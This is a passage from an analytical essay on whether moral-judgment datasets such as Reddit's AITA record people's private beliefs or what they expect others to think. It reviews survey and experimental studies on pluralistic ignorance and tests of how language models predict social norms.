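| Dataset | Comments blaming the poster | Private share if defenders comment twice as often | Private share if condemners comment twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botzer and colleagues | 36% | 53% | 22% |
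| Plepi and colleagues | 30% | 46% | 18% |
| Hou and colleagues | 30% | 46% | 17% |

The three datasets give similar figures, but all three contain only people who chose to comment, so their agreement doesn't show what silent readers think. Depending on whether readers who condemn a poster are twice or half as likely to comment as other readers, the rate of condemnation among all readers could be less than a fifth or about half.

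Nobody has measured how much more often readers comment when they agree with the forum's majority than when they disagree. The closest evidence comes from the experiment by Chen and colleagues, which required every participant to give a verdict. Participants' first answers matched the forum's majority eight percentage points less often than commenters' verdicts did. If comment rates alone caused that gap, rather than persuasion or differences between the two groups, readers who agreed with the majority would be commenting about 1.4 times as often as those who disagreed. That would exaggerate most majorities and reverse only close ones.

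### Which conflicts get told

The conflicts that reach the forum are also a selection. People post when they are unsure whether they were wrong, or when someone has accused them and they want support. They seldom ask about clearly acceptable acts, such as returning a library book, and someone who has clearly done something terrible may not want to hear what strangers think of it.

Posters and commenters are mostly different people. Hou and colleagues report that about 2.44 million users had taken part in the forum by 2022. Of these, 1.72 million had only commented and 504,000 had only posted, which leaves about 218,000 who had done both. Nearly nine out of ten commenters had therefore never posted a conflict of their own.

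Most of the posts are about domestic life. Family disputes made up about half of the 36,163 posts that Hou and colleagues analysed, and romantic relationships more than a quarter. Only 65 posts were about society at large. Much of the evidence that online moral talk is a performance concerns politics, which hardly appears in this material. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* reports that most posts combine at least two topics, such as family and money, so a dispute about a bill may really be about a family relationship.

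Readers get the poster's side of the story. Vice describes a common pattern in which the title sounds damning and the text below it supplies an excuse. One poster asked about deliberately stopping a classmate from winning an award and making her cry, and the forum's verdict was NTA. The psychologist Peter Ditto told Vice that people tend to explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character. AITA posters describe their own circumstances and usually leave out their opponent's, so readers come to see the conflict as the poster does.

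The woman who declined to chip in would mention that she barely knew her colleague, but she might leave out that the colleague had once covered her shifts for a week. If readers who knew only the first fact voted NTA, their verdict would be sincere and perhaps correct for the story they read. It would still be poor evidence of what they think about declining to chip in, and worse evidence of what her office thinks. The problem grows if a dataset keeps only the title, because the title often lacks the details that led to the verdict.

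Men and women also seem to bring different stories. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, examined 33,421 posts whose authors gave their age and gender. The odds that the forum blamed the author were 2.21 times as high for men as for women. Betti and colleagues then used language models to pair men's posts with similar posts by women, also matched on age and topic. In 699 such pairs, the forum blamed the men 6 percentage points more often.

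Some pairs were a poor match, so five people checked a sample of 100. In the pairs they judged similar, the difference was 3 points, which was not statistically significant. In the remaining pairs, it was 30 points. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from what men and women post about. One suggestion is that men are more willing to share stories in which they may have behaved badly, while women more often post to get support.

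The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports, since the estimate for the similar pairs is compatible with a bias of anywhere from 10 points in men's favour to 16 points against them. It is also compatible with the small effect that Hou and colleagues found. If 63% to 81% of commenters are women, as the 2019 survey and Hou and colleagues' sample suggest, a 3-point preference for one's own gender would put male posters at a disadvantage of only a point or two. A model trained on the forum could still learn to associate men with blame, because its training data would include the verdicts but not the conflicts that men and women chose not to post.

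Some stories are invented. In the 2019 survey, 0.2% of respondents said their main reason for using the forum was "shitposting", or posting deliberate nonsense, but this figure may be unreliable because people who invent stories may also give false answers in a survey. Paid participants invent stories too. When Yudkin and colleagues asked people for a true experience, some submitted identical ChatGPT-written stories about a birthday party.

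Invented posts are a bigger problem for claims about which conflicts people really have than for the verdicts, because readers who believe a story can judge it sincerely, as they would a case in a psychology experiment. A writer who wants attention also has reason to make the conflict more outrageous than real ones usually are.

### Which posts do well

Researchers often keep only posts with a minimum number of comments, so a post's popularity affects whether it enters a dataset. Botzer and colleagues looked at whether popular posts tend to show the poster in a good light. They trained a classifier on AITA comments to recognise, with 89% accuracy, whether a comment blames the poster. They then applied it to ten other Reddit forums for advice, confessions and conversation, labelling each post from 2018 by its top comment.

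Posts whose top comment sided with the author had higher scores. Botzer and colleagues argue that the link is causal, because a post's text exists before anyone votes on it. But their label comes from the top comment, which appears after the post and reaches the top through votes, so the order of events does not settle which causes which. Readers who like an author may upvote both the post and a comment that defends her, and early votes can attract more votes.

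The result also comes from forums other than AITA, where Botzer and colleagues could not check how well their classifier worked. If AITA's readers reward sympathetic authors in the same way, datasets of popular posts will contain too many conflicts in which the author was wronged. Part of NTA's two-to-one lead over YTA would then reflect which stories readers like to see.

### The same kinds of conflict outside Reddit

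Yudkin and colleagues ran the largest check of whether AITA resembles moral life elsewhere. Their first study covers 369,161 posts and 11.28 million comments from April 2018 to July 2021. They read several hundred posts and drew up a list of 29 types of dilemma, such as broken promises, rudeness and unintended harm. More than 1,200 online participants used the list to label 5,090 posts, and a language model trained on those labels classified the rest.

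The most common type, in 44% of posts, was doing something that another person in a relationship disapproves of. On average, 31% of the verdicts on a post were negative, weighted by upvotes. This share was highest for cheating, at 45%, and lowest for failing to do what someone wanted or expected, at 24%. The woman with the closed purse might belong in this last group, which is also a frequent source of doubt.

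Deliberate harm drew 39%, less than lying or cheating. The gravest harms probably never reach the forum, as Yudkin and colleagues point out, so the posts about harm may be milder examples of their kind than the posts about dishonesty. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that people think lying is worse than hurting someone.

Upvotes mattered less than one might expect from research on herding. Negative verdicts weighted by upvotes correlated at 0.96 with a plain count of comments, so posts that look bad on one measure nearly always look bad on the other, although the exact percentages may differ.

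In the second study, 510 people from a sample matched to the US census described an experience that had made them worry about being "in the wrong". Another 144 people sorted these stories into the 29 types and rated how far each writer was in the wrong. Yudkin and colleagues then compared the types across the two sources.

| Comparison | What they compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| How common each type is | 29 types, AITA posts against new stories | 0.73 |
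| How harshly people judge each type | 29 types, AITA verdicts against ratings of wrongness | 0.68 |
| Verdicts on individual posts | 5,090 AITA posts, Reddit's verdicts against online participants' | 0.59 |

The first row shows that Americans in general report similar kinds of dilemma to those on Reddit, although unintended harm was the most common type in the new stories. The second row addresses the worry that people use "asshole" to condemn a person and "wrong" to condemn an act. Types of behaviour that earn more YTAs on Reddit also tend to be rated more wrong, so the two judgments seem to match fairly closely across types. They could still differ in a single case, for example when someone makes a fair complaint in a cruel way.

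The second study used new stories and new judges, so it does not compare verdicts on the same cases. Contributors were also asked for experiences that had caused worry, so the sample leans toward doubtful cases, as AITA does, and cannot show what that selection leaves out.

Only the last row of the table compares verdicts on the same posts. It comes from the first study, where the participants who sorted the 5,090 posts also gave their own verdicts. A correlation of 0.59 is substantial, but the two groups could still have disagreed on many individual posts. Some of the disagreement is noise, because each post had only three or four readers, and the condemnation rate from three readers must be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. But Yudkin and colleagues chose equal numbers of condemned, acquitted and disputed posts, and having so many clear cases at both ends tends to raise a correlation.

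None of these correlations would reveal the distortion in the formula. Suppose 60% of participants condemned the posters in one group of posts and 40% did in another, but only 43% and 25% of Reddit comments did, because defenders commented twice as often as condemners. Both sources would rank the groups in the same order, and the correlation would be high. Yet most participants would condemn the posters in the first group, while most comments would defend them. Detecting this requires comparing the levels of condemnation post by post.

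### How much people moralise elsewhere

Every AITA thread contains moral judgments because the forum exists to collect them. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) report that ordinary talk contains very few. They asked 581 Americans how much of their daily conversation touched on morality, and the average answer was 21.5%. They then analysed recordings from 542 other people who had carried a device that captured short snippets of sound through the day. Trained readers found moral content in 4.7% of about 51,000 snippets, even counting plain uses of words like "right" and "wrong".

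Being online does not by itself seem to make people moralise more. A third study, of about 112,000 private Facebook posts, found moral content in only 2.2%. Its methods differed from those of the other two, since a trained classifier labelled most of the posts, and the people who prepared its training data did not agree especially well on what counted as moral. Atari and colleagues think moral language may be more common on platforms like Twitter, where people write for a broad audience, and they chose private posts partly for that reason.

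The contrast matters to anyone who treats a norm corpus as a picture of daily life. In most offices, some people contribute to a colleague's leaving present, some don't, and no one mentions it again. People post to AITA about the occasion when a co-worker called someone cheap for not contributing. A model trained on such threads might learn how people argue about leaving presents, but it would have little evidence for empirical expectations, such as how often people refuse to contribute or how often anyone minds.

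People may think about morality more often than they talk about it. Atari and colleagues note that people keep some moral feelings to themselves, and that when they estimate how often they talk about morality, they may include things they only imagined saying. Some of the difference between 21.5% and 4.7% may therefore be judgments that people made about one another but never voiced.

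## How far private belief and public expectation differ when both are measured

Researchers have to ask people about both their private views and what they think others expect, because conversation and posts cannot show how far the two differ. If the answers nearly always match, it hardly matters which one a norm corpus records.

### Matching other people's ratings

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2008), Krupka and Weber introduced a game that measures normative expectations. Participants read about a situation and rate each action the person in it could take on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". In the practice example, someone finds a wallet in a coffee shop and can take it, ask other people whether it is theirs, leave it alone or give it to the manager. At the end, the experimenter picks one action at random, and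 anyone whose rating of it matches the most common rating in the session earns $5.

The payment gives people a reason to set aside their own opinions. Suppose the invented office played this game about the envelope. A woman who thinks it is fine not to give, but expects most colleagues to choose "somewhat inappropriate", can earn the money only by choosing it too. Her colleagues have the same incentive, so the whole office could choose "somewhat inappropriate" even though only 30 of the 100 privately think not giving is wrong. The game therefore measures what people expect of one another, not what they privately believe.

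Krupka and Weber had 115 people rate choices in the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide $10 with a stranger. In one version, the decider starts with all the money and can give some away. In the other, each person starts with $5 and the decider can give or take. In the giving version, 66% of raters called giving the stranger $4 "somewhat appropriate". Taking $1 in the other version produces the same split of $6 and $4, but raters most often called it "somewhat inappropriate". When other volunteers played for real money, 18% split it equally in the giving version and 37% in the taking version, excluding the few who gave away more than half. The difference was in the direction predicted from the ratings.

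In a game that measures norms by asking players to match one another's answers, players could also match by a method unrelated to norms, such as always ticking the first box. *The coordinating power of social norms* (2021) reports experiments in which more than 3,000 people had another way to match. The game still measured norms well, especially where people had clear expectations about how to behave.

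However, many players misunderstand the matching game. When *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study with an online sample of Americans, about half of those who played the game failed a question about the instructions on their first try. The instructions ask whether "you believe" an option is appropriate, but players are paid for matching other players' answers. Annotators who build norm corpora face a similar mismatch when they have to say what is wrong but know that a reviewer will check their work.

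The confusion seems to have had little effect on the ratings. Huffman and colleagues found no significant difference between paid and unpaid players. In *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, König-Kersting (2024) ran two experiments with more than 1,200 online workers. Their answers were much the same whether or not the instructions drew attention to the paid matching.

Strimling and colleagues could cite this to support their view that people who rate behaviour are already reporting a common standard. But people's own opinions about dividing $10 may match what they expect others to think, in which case they would give the same answer whichever they were reporting. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need questions on which private views and expectations differ.

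### One's own view, then a guess

*Measuring Norms* (Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough, 2022) describes a two-step method that Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao published in 2009. People first say which action they personally think is most appropriate, with no payment for any particular answer. They then earn money for predicting how others answered. In the office, the two steps would show the 40-point gap between private views and the average guess.

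Unlike in the matching game, the correct guess doesn't depend on what other people guess. The first step is the weak one, because nobody can check whether people report their own views honestly. If 60 people in the office claimed to think it wrong, and the average guess stayed at 70, the measured gap would be only 10 points. Dishonest answers can therefore hide pluralistic ignorance or make it appear where there is none, as may have happened among the Princeton students.

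Aycinena and colleagues tried to provoke such dishonesty. They asked people for their views on a variant of the dictator game and, in some conditions, gave them a reason to misreport by letting third parties penalise them. The effect was fairly small and not statistically significant, but few people have a reputation to protect over how to split a few dollars. Further analysis suggested that people misreport only if they are aware of what they could gain by lying, and the researchers advise caution when using the method to study sensitive local norms. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (2025), a wider review by Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, calls social desirability bias a pervasive threat to survey and experimental data.

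Huffman and colleagues also used two steps, with different people in each. An unpaid group rated the choices in the dictator game, and others earned money for guessing the first group's most common ratings. The figures below are averages for choices that left the decider with more than half the money, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

| Version of the game | Unpaid ratings | Paid guesses about those ratings |
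|---|---|---|
| Decider gives | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| Decider takes | −0.68 | −0.64 |

The guesses were almost exactly right, but the first group did not give purely private views. Their instructions defined "socially appropriate" as behaviour that most people agree is correct or ethical, so both groups had to think about other people's opinions.

### Hiding an answer in a count

In a list experiment, no one has to say that they hold an embarrassing view. The researcher learns how common the view is in the group but not who holds it.

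Suppose the 100 people in the office are randomly split into two groups of 50. The first group sees four statements about unrelated matters, such as "The kitchen should close at six". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, and the average is 2.0. The second group sees the same four statements and a fifth, "It is wrong not to chip in for a leaving present". Their average is 2.3.

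Because the groups were assigned at random, both should agree with about the same number of the first four statements on average. The extra 0.3 therefore comes from the fifth, so about 30% of the office think it wrong not to chip in, compared with the 60% who said so at the staff meeting. A person's count reveals her view of the fifth statement only if she agrees with all five or none, so researchers choose lists where this rarely happens.

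The method needs large samples. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about one statement, an estimate from two groups of 50 people has a margin of error of about 40 percentage points, so a real office would learn almost nothing from it. With 750 people in each group, the margin would fall to about 10 points.

### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, combined a paid guess with a list experiment to compare men's private views with the views they expected other men to hold. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and asked them anonymously whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87% agreed. The men attended in groups of 30 from the same part of the city and on average knew about half of the others in their group. When they could earn money by correctly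 guessing how many of their group had agreed, about three quarters guessed too low.

In a national online survey of about 1,500 men of the same age, 82% agreed and 92% underestimated how many others agreed. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that misperceptions were stronger here because these men were not guessing about their neighbours.

The share of men who guess too low does not measure the size of the gap. If 26 men in a group of 30 agree, only four possible guesses are too high (27 to 30), while 26 are too low (0 to 25), so men who had no idea would mostly underestimate. The results Bursztyn and colleagues got when they corrected the guesses are more convincing evidence that these beliefs mattered.

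The researchers told a random half of the men how many in their group had really agreed. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who weren't told, 23% chose the service. The share was 9 points higher among the informed men, and the whole increase came from those who had underestimated that number. Three to five months later, 6% of the uninformed men reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, and the share was 10 points higher among the informed men. The study was too small to detect a change in employment.

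The effect more likely came from changed expectations than from changed private opinions, because it was the same size when Bursztyn and colleagues counted only men who had supported women working before the correction. The correction might still have changed some men's private opinions.

The men probably did not exaggerate their support to please researchers from foreign universities by enough to explain the results. A list experiment with half of the national sample put support at 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly, though an experiment of this size could miss an exaggeration of several points. The low guesses also do not seem to come from men expecting other men to lie to the researchers. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked for guesses about other men's true opinions rather than their answers, the guesses were almost the same.

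The gap may depend on how researchers word the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh that largely reproduced the underestimation, but three questions about how women's work affects the family gave markedly different patterns. A man could agree that women "should be allowed to work" and still disapprove when a neighbour with small children takes a job. Other men's low guesses of support may partly reflect that disapproval.

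The gap between private belief and public expectation may differ even between rules of thumb about the same situation. A worker can write "Women should be able to work" or "A mother should put her children first", and people could be badly wrong about how many others accept one but nearly right about the other.

### Paying for climate action

The largest survey to ask about both private belief and public expectation covered almost 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. It found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to help address climate change, but on average people believed only 43% were. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026), which used the survey to test AI models, reports an average gap across countries of 28.7 percentage points. The gap was 12 points in Thailand and 13 in France,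 but 37 in Peru and 44 in Guinea.

Uninformed guessing can't account for all of this. Someone who knew nothing and guessed half would have been 19 points too low, and the average guess was lower still. Since the average guess put the majority in the minority, a worker who shared that belief would have been wrong when writing down what most people support.

The survey measured willingness to pay, which is not exactly the same as a personal normative belief that people ought to pay. Someone on a low income might think that everyone who can afford it should contribute and still be unwilling to do so herself. Respondents also did not have to pay after saying they would. If many of the 69% who said yes would in fact refuse, the average guess of 43% might predict behaviour better than people's own answers. Respondents would then have misjudged what others say more than what others would do.

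### Rating the same act twice

Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, asked participants in Cologne to rate the same actions twice on a six-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. In one rating, participants gave their own opinion, "independently of the opinion of others". In the other, they judged each action by society's opinion, regardless of their own, and earned €0.30 whenever they matched the most common answer.

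The 250 participants rated choices in four games about money. In separate sessions in Bonn, other people rated further games, and 47 of them also rated ten everyday situations. These included a neighbour who pays a painter in cash so that no one pays tax, a customer who keeps €5 too much in change, an employee who calls in sick to extend a holiday, and a graduate who travels on an old student card.

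| What people rated | Correlation between own and society's rating | Cases where the two ratings differed |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 0.72 | 50% |
| Dictator game with a tax on gifts | 0.65 | 56% |
| Ultimatum game (accepting or refusing an offer) | 0.74 | 50% |
| Paying to punish an unfair division | 0.76 | 48% |
| Contributing to a common fund | 0.75 | 48% |
| Returning money to someone who trusted you with it | 0.13 | 77% |
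| Ten everyday situations | 0.10 to 0.59 | 45% to 70% |

These situations are the closest match to norm-corpus items in the studies reported here, and the two ratings often differed. The lower correlations don't necessarily mean that private views and expectations differ more in daily life than in the games. Each game offers several choices, and nearly everyone thinks that keeping all the money is worse than sharing it equally, which raises the correlation. An everyday situation offers only one act to rate, so its correlation measures only whether people who personally judge the act more harshly also expect society to. At a correlation of 0.10, a person's own opinion barely predicts what she thinks others believe.

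The percentages may also exaggerate the disagreement, because they count a difference of one step on the scale, and some people would choose a different step if they answered the same question again. Differences within individuals also do not amount to pluralistic ignorance. If one person rates a favour to a friend's daughter 2 and thinks society would rate it 3, while another rates it 3 and thinks society would rate it 2, both have a gap, but the average private rating and the average expected rating are identical.

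People's average ratings differed from the average ratings they attributed to society in nine of the eleven games, but not always in the same direction. In the dictator game, people judged keeping more money less harshly than they thought society would. They judged lying about a die roll to earn more, and keeping money they could have given to charity, more harshly than they thought society would. A developer therefore can't infer private beliefs from expectations by assuming that people are always more lenient in private.

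About four weeks after rating the four games, the Cologne participants played them for money. Bašić and Verrina modelled the value of an action *a* to a player as

*U*(*a*) = *βπ*(*a*) + *γS*(*a*) + *δP*(*a*)

where *π* is the money it brings, *S* is the player's rating of it by society's opinion and *P* is the player's own rating. The weights *β*, *γ* and *δ* show how much each of these matters. Half of the players chose in private. The others knew that they would have to stand up afterwards, say their first name and read their choices aloud.

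Across the games, the weight on society's opinion was 0.51 in private and 0.97 in public, while the weight on the player's own opinion was almost the same in both (0.93 and 0.94). If the two ratings were just noisy measures of the same belief, an audience should not have increased the weight on only one of them. The effect was clear in only two of the four games, but it is some of the best evidence that people hold the two standards separately and that an audience makes them act more on the one they attribute to others.

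Players chose how to divide money rather than whom to blame, so the result may not apply to AITA verdicts. Few of the players are likely to have known one another well, so they had less to lose by ignoring what others thought than people in an office or on a forum with regulars.

Bašić and Verrina also tested whether people had stated noble principles and then acted on them to impress the researchers. In a new experiment with 208 people, some played under a procedure that prevented anyone from linking their choices to their names or faces. These players' own ratings predicted their choices about as well as other players' ratings predicted theirs. This suggests the link between stated principles and behaviour did not come only from a wish to impress. The experiment tests the ratings themselves less directly, since people had given them online before coming to the laboratory.

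### Weddings, chores and noise

The large gaps on record concern women's work, climate policy, race and student drinking. Researchers tend to study subjects where they already suspect people misjudge one another, so these gaps are probably larger than those for a randomly chosen norm. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) lists subjects on which pluralistic ignorance is known in humans, as the basis for a test of simulated AI agents. It cites only one study for social and relationship norms, the category that includes wedding spending and tipping, and that study dates from 1932.

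Some gaps may be larger than others partly because people talk less about those subjects. In another national survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, many Saudi men said they rarely discussed with male friends and relatives whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Misperceptions were very large among these men and very small among those who discussed it often. We can't tell from the survey whether talking reduced the misperceptions, since men with open-minded friends may find the subject easier to raise. But if it did, people should know one another's views best on matters they complain about freely.

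By that reasoning, the gap is probably small for noise. Neighbours can hear a blender at 5am, nobody defends it, and calling it rude carries no political risk. The gap is harder to predict for chores, because they happen inside the home and a couple may not know much about how others divide the work or feel about it. It could be larger for weddings, because guests who resent having to buy an expensive present or leave their children at home have good reason not to tell the hosts, who may then assume that everyone approves.

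These are conjectures, and none of the studies reported here measured both private beliefs and expectations on items from a norm corpus. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) covers similar subject matter, using the matching game to study tipping and punctuality, where customs differ between countries. But matching ratings measure what people expect of one another, and would have to be compared with people's own views to show a gap.

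A large gap between private belief and public expectation may not change an item's label. If 95% of people privately think it rude to run a blender at 5am, they could underestimate agreement by 29 points, as in the climate survey, and still expect two thirds to agree, so the label would be "rude" either way. If 40% privately think it wrong to ban children from a wedding, but people guess that 55% do, a gap of 15 points reverses the label. Gaps therefore matter most for contested items. AITA contains many of these, while ETHICS was designed to exclude them.

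A direct test would need workers' own opinions of the rules as well as their guesses about how many people agree with the rules. Social Chemistry 101 has only the guesses, which are close to the second step of Bicchieri and Xiao's method. Workers were not paid extra for accurate guesses, but the matching-game experiments suggest that this may not matter much.

Researchers could measure private belief by asking a similar group of Americans whether they themselves agree with the 400 rules that have 50 guesses each. They would also need to collect new guesses, because the originals date from 2019 and 2020 and opinions may have changed. For the more sensitive rules, a list experiment could check whether people were answering honestly. With 50 private answers per rule, the estimated share who agree would typically have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. That would be enough to detect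 a gap as large as the climate survey's on a single rule, but finding smaller gaps would require averaging over many rules.

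## Whether language models separate what people believe from what they expect of each other

A language model learns about people from what they write, and most of them write with readers in mind. If people often write things they don't believe, a model might not be able to learn their actual beliefs from that text, however much of it there is.

### Many private majorities, one set of statements

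In the invented office, 60 of the 100 people said at the staff meeting that it was wrong not to chip in. Suppose a model trains on those 100 statements and has no other information about the office. Let *p* be the share of people who privately think it wrong, *s* the share of them who say so, and *f* the share of everyone else who say so anyway. The share of statements that condemn the woman is then

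*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

The training text contains only *q*, which is 0.6. Very different offices would produce it.

| People who privately think her wrong | How many of them say so | How many of the others say so anyway | Total who say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 of 70 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 |
| 90 | 60 | 0 of 10 | 60 |

The first row is the office as described so far, but any value of *p* from 0 to 100% will fit with a suitable *s* and *f*. Training rewards a model for predicting the statements, which are the same in every row, so it does not favor one row over another. A million more statements from similar offices would make the estimate of *q* more precise but leave *p* as uncertain as before. In statistical terms, the data do not identify *p*.

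But web text contains much more than statements made at meetings, including evidence about *s* and *f*. People confess on forums that they paid up and resented it. Novels give both a character's polite words and her thoughts. Newspapers report surveys that asked people for their private views and their guesses about other people's, and essayists complain about hypocrisy. If a model could learn from this evidence that everyone who minds says so, and that three in seven of those who don't mind condemn the woman anyway, it could calculate that *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), or 30%.

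The result depends heavily on *f*. If the model estimated *f* at 20%, *p* would be 50%, and if it estimated *f* at 50%, *p* would be 20%. Texts about hypocrisy are also poor evidence of how common it is, because forum readers enjoy shocking confessions and novelists are less interested in characters who say what they think and pay their share. Survey reports are better evidence, but they cover few subjects. A model could therefore learn from web text that private and public views differ without learning how large the difference is for leaving presents.

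Some evidence suggests that models can infer a belief that would explain what people say. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that such training shifted models' choices towards the underlying belief, even on kinds of items left out of the training. This helps only if the reactions are sincere. A model trained this way on the 60 condemnations would presumably shift towards condemning the woman, although half of the people who condemned her don't mind what she did.

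### Predicting the common standard

Strimling and colleagues combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios. Each of 555 American raters scored 50 of these, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. Four models then estimated the average rating of every scenario on the same 0 to 9 scale.

| Model | Average error | Raters with a larger error | The same, with the model's estimates rounded to whole numbers |
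|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5 was closer to the average than every rater. When it was limited to whole numbers, as the raters were, it was closer than all but two of them. These models are from 2025, and current ones may do better.

A model has an advantage over the raters in matching the average rating, because the raters were not trying to match it. Suppose half of Americans rate a behaviour 2 and the other half rate it 8. A model that outputs 5 matches the average exactly, while every person misses it by 3 points. But nobody holds the view that a 5 represents, and the model's answer doesn't show that people disagree.

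The models also made similar mistakes, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. All four overestimated how appropriate Americans find kissing at the cinema by 1.5 to 3 points and underestimated how appropriate they find mumbling there by 2 to 3 points. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films often show people kissing in cinemas but rarely show this annoying the people nearby. If they are right, fiction can mislead a model about ordinary manners, even though it might also teach the model about private feelings.

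The results are good evidence that models have learned a common standard, meaning the centre of American ratings. They cannot by themselves show that models have learned what people privately believe, because the raters answered only one question, and it is unclear whether they reported a shared standard or their own opinions. The shared standard and people's own opinions are probably almost identical for something like shouting in church, as they are for the clear cases in ETHICS. A better test would use subjects on which the two are known to differ.

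### Predicting a known misjudgment

People in the 125-country survey greatly underestimated one another's willingness to pay for climate policy. Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to estimate what people in each country guessed, on average, about others' willingness to pay. Some prompts gave only the country's name, while others added facts about the country, including the share of people who had said they were willing.

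| Model | Average error, country name only | Average error, private willingness added | Average gap predicted with all information (survey: 28.7) | Correlation with the survey's gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 points | 5.4 points | 27.3 points | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 24.0 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 15.4 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.2 | 0.15 |

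Claude and Llama were better at predicting what people thought their compatriots believed when they had the private figure. With all the information, Claude did about as well as a regression fitted to the survey data. GPT and Gemini got worse with the private figure. Their estimates stayed too close to it, as if people judged their compatriots nearly correctly, and they predicted only about half of the real gap between private and perceived beliefs. On 24 questions about American climate policy, the average error was 3.7 points for Llama, 8.3 for Claude and 17 for GPT, while Gemini gave no usable answers.

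Given only a country's name, the models missed by about 7 points. By a rough calculation from how well the regression fits, using the same average figure for every country would produce errors of about the same size. The models' estimates seem to reflect roughly how low people guess overall, but these errors are not evidence that the estimates capture where people guess lower. With fuller information, all four models were less accurate for poorer countries and those with fewer internet users, which contribute less text to training data.

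Powdthavee and Geiger doubt that the models had memorised the survey, since its country figures appear only in a chart and on an interactive website. GPT's training data end in October 2023, before the survey was published, and its error when given only country names was not much larger than Claude's. The instructions are a bigger problem. To prevent recall, Powdthavee and Geiger told every model to ignore memorised statistics about climate opinions, "pluralistic ignorance, or survey results". For a model that has learned what pluralistic ignorance means, this is a strong hint that people misjudge each other's views.

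The models also did not have to estimate private willingness, because Powdthavee and Geiger took that part of the gap from the survey. The study therefore shows that some models can predict a misjudgment that researchers have written about for years. Hardly anyone has published research on similar misjudgments about presents for departing colleagues or wedding guests, so a model would have to generalise from other subjects.

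### The same scenario, two questions

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked people and models two questions about the same scenarios. Each scenario set a local custom against a personal preference. In one, a diner in an American restaurant can tip 15–20% or round the bill to the nearest dollar. The 200 participants, from five countries, said what they would do themselves and what people would consider socially appropriate.

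People's answers differed only modestly when they were asked what they would do and what was appropriate. Americans said they would follow their personal preference less often than they considered it appropriate, perhaps because they would be polite even where nobody requires it. The six models chose the preference 32.6% of the time when asked what they would do and 15.3% when asked what was appropriate, so they distinguish the two questions but seem to exaggerate the difference. They also matched the human majority better on what is appropriate than on personal choice, which fits the idea that models learn the common standard more easily from text.

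The comparison is limited because people would not always do what they think they ought to do, and because it is unclear what a model's answer about its own behaviour refers to. The answers were also unstable. One of the models, OLMo, picked the customary action for itself 42% of the time when that option came first and 88% when it came second. That change is much larger than the gap between the answers to the two questions.

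### Text written under pressure

The clearest case of pressure on public speech changing what models write comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches official ideology. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, shared long runs of wording with these articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that named particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread elsewhere.

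To test whether such text has an effect, Waight and colleagues continued training Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its original training data, on Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

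Commercial models show a matching pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they did so about half the time. Waight and colleagues also studied 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

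Nobody outside the companies can compare a commercial model with a copy trained without this text, and Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone. Together, the studies make a strong case. They also show that the pressure did not erase the other view, because the same commercial model gave a less favourable answer when asked in English.

This is harder to apply to an advice forum. Much of the Chinese text repeats one government's script, whereas preference falsification on AITA would come from thousands of people who each adjust what they write. Waight and colleagues expect the most influence where an institution produces a lot of consistently worded text in a language that is otherwise scarce in the training data, and English is the most common language in that data. They also did not compare the models' answers with Chinese citizens' private opinions, and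 some citizens may sincerely hold the official view.

### What models answer by default

The climate study and the study of American manners both asked for predictions, so they reveal little about what a model answers when nobody specifies whose view they want. If a user asks "Was I wrong not to chip in?", a model could answer that she was wrong even if it can correctly estimate that 30 of her 100 colleagues privately object.

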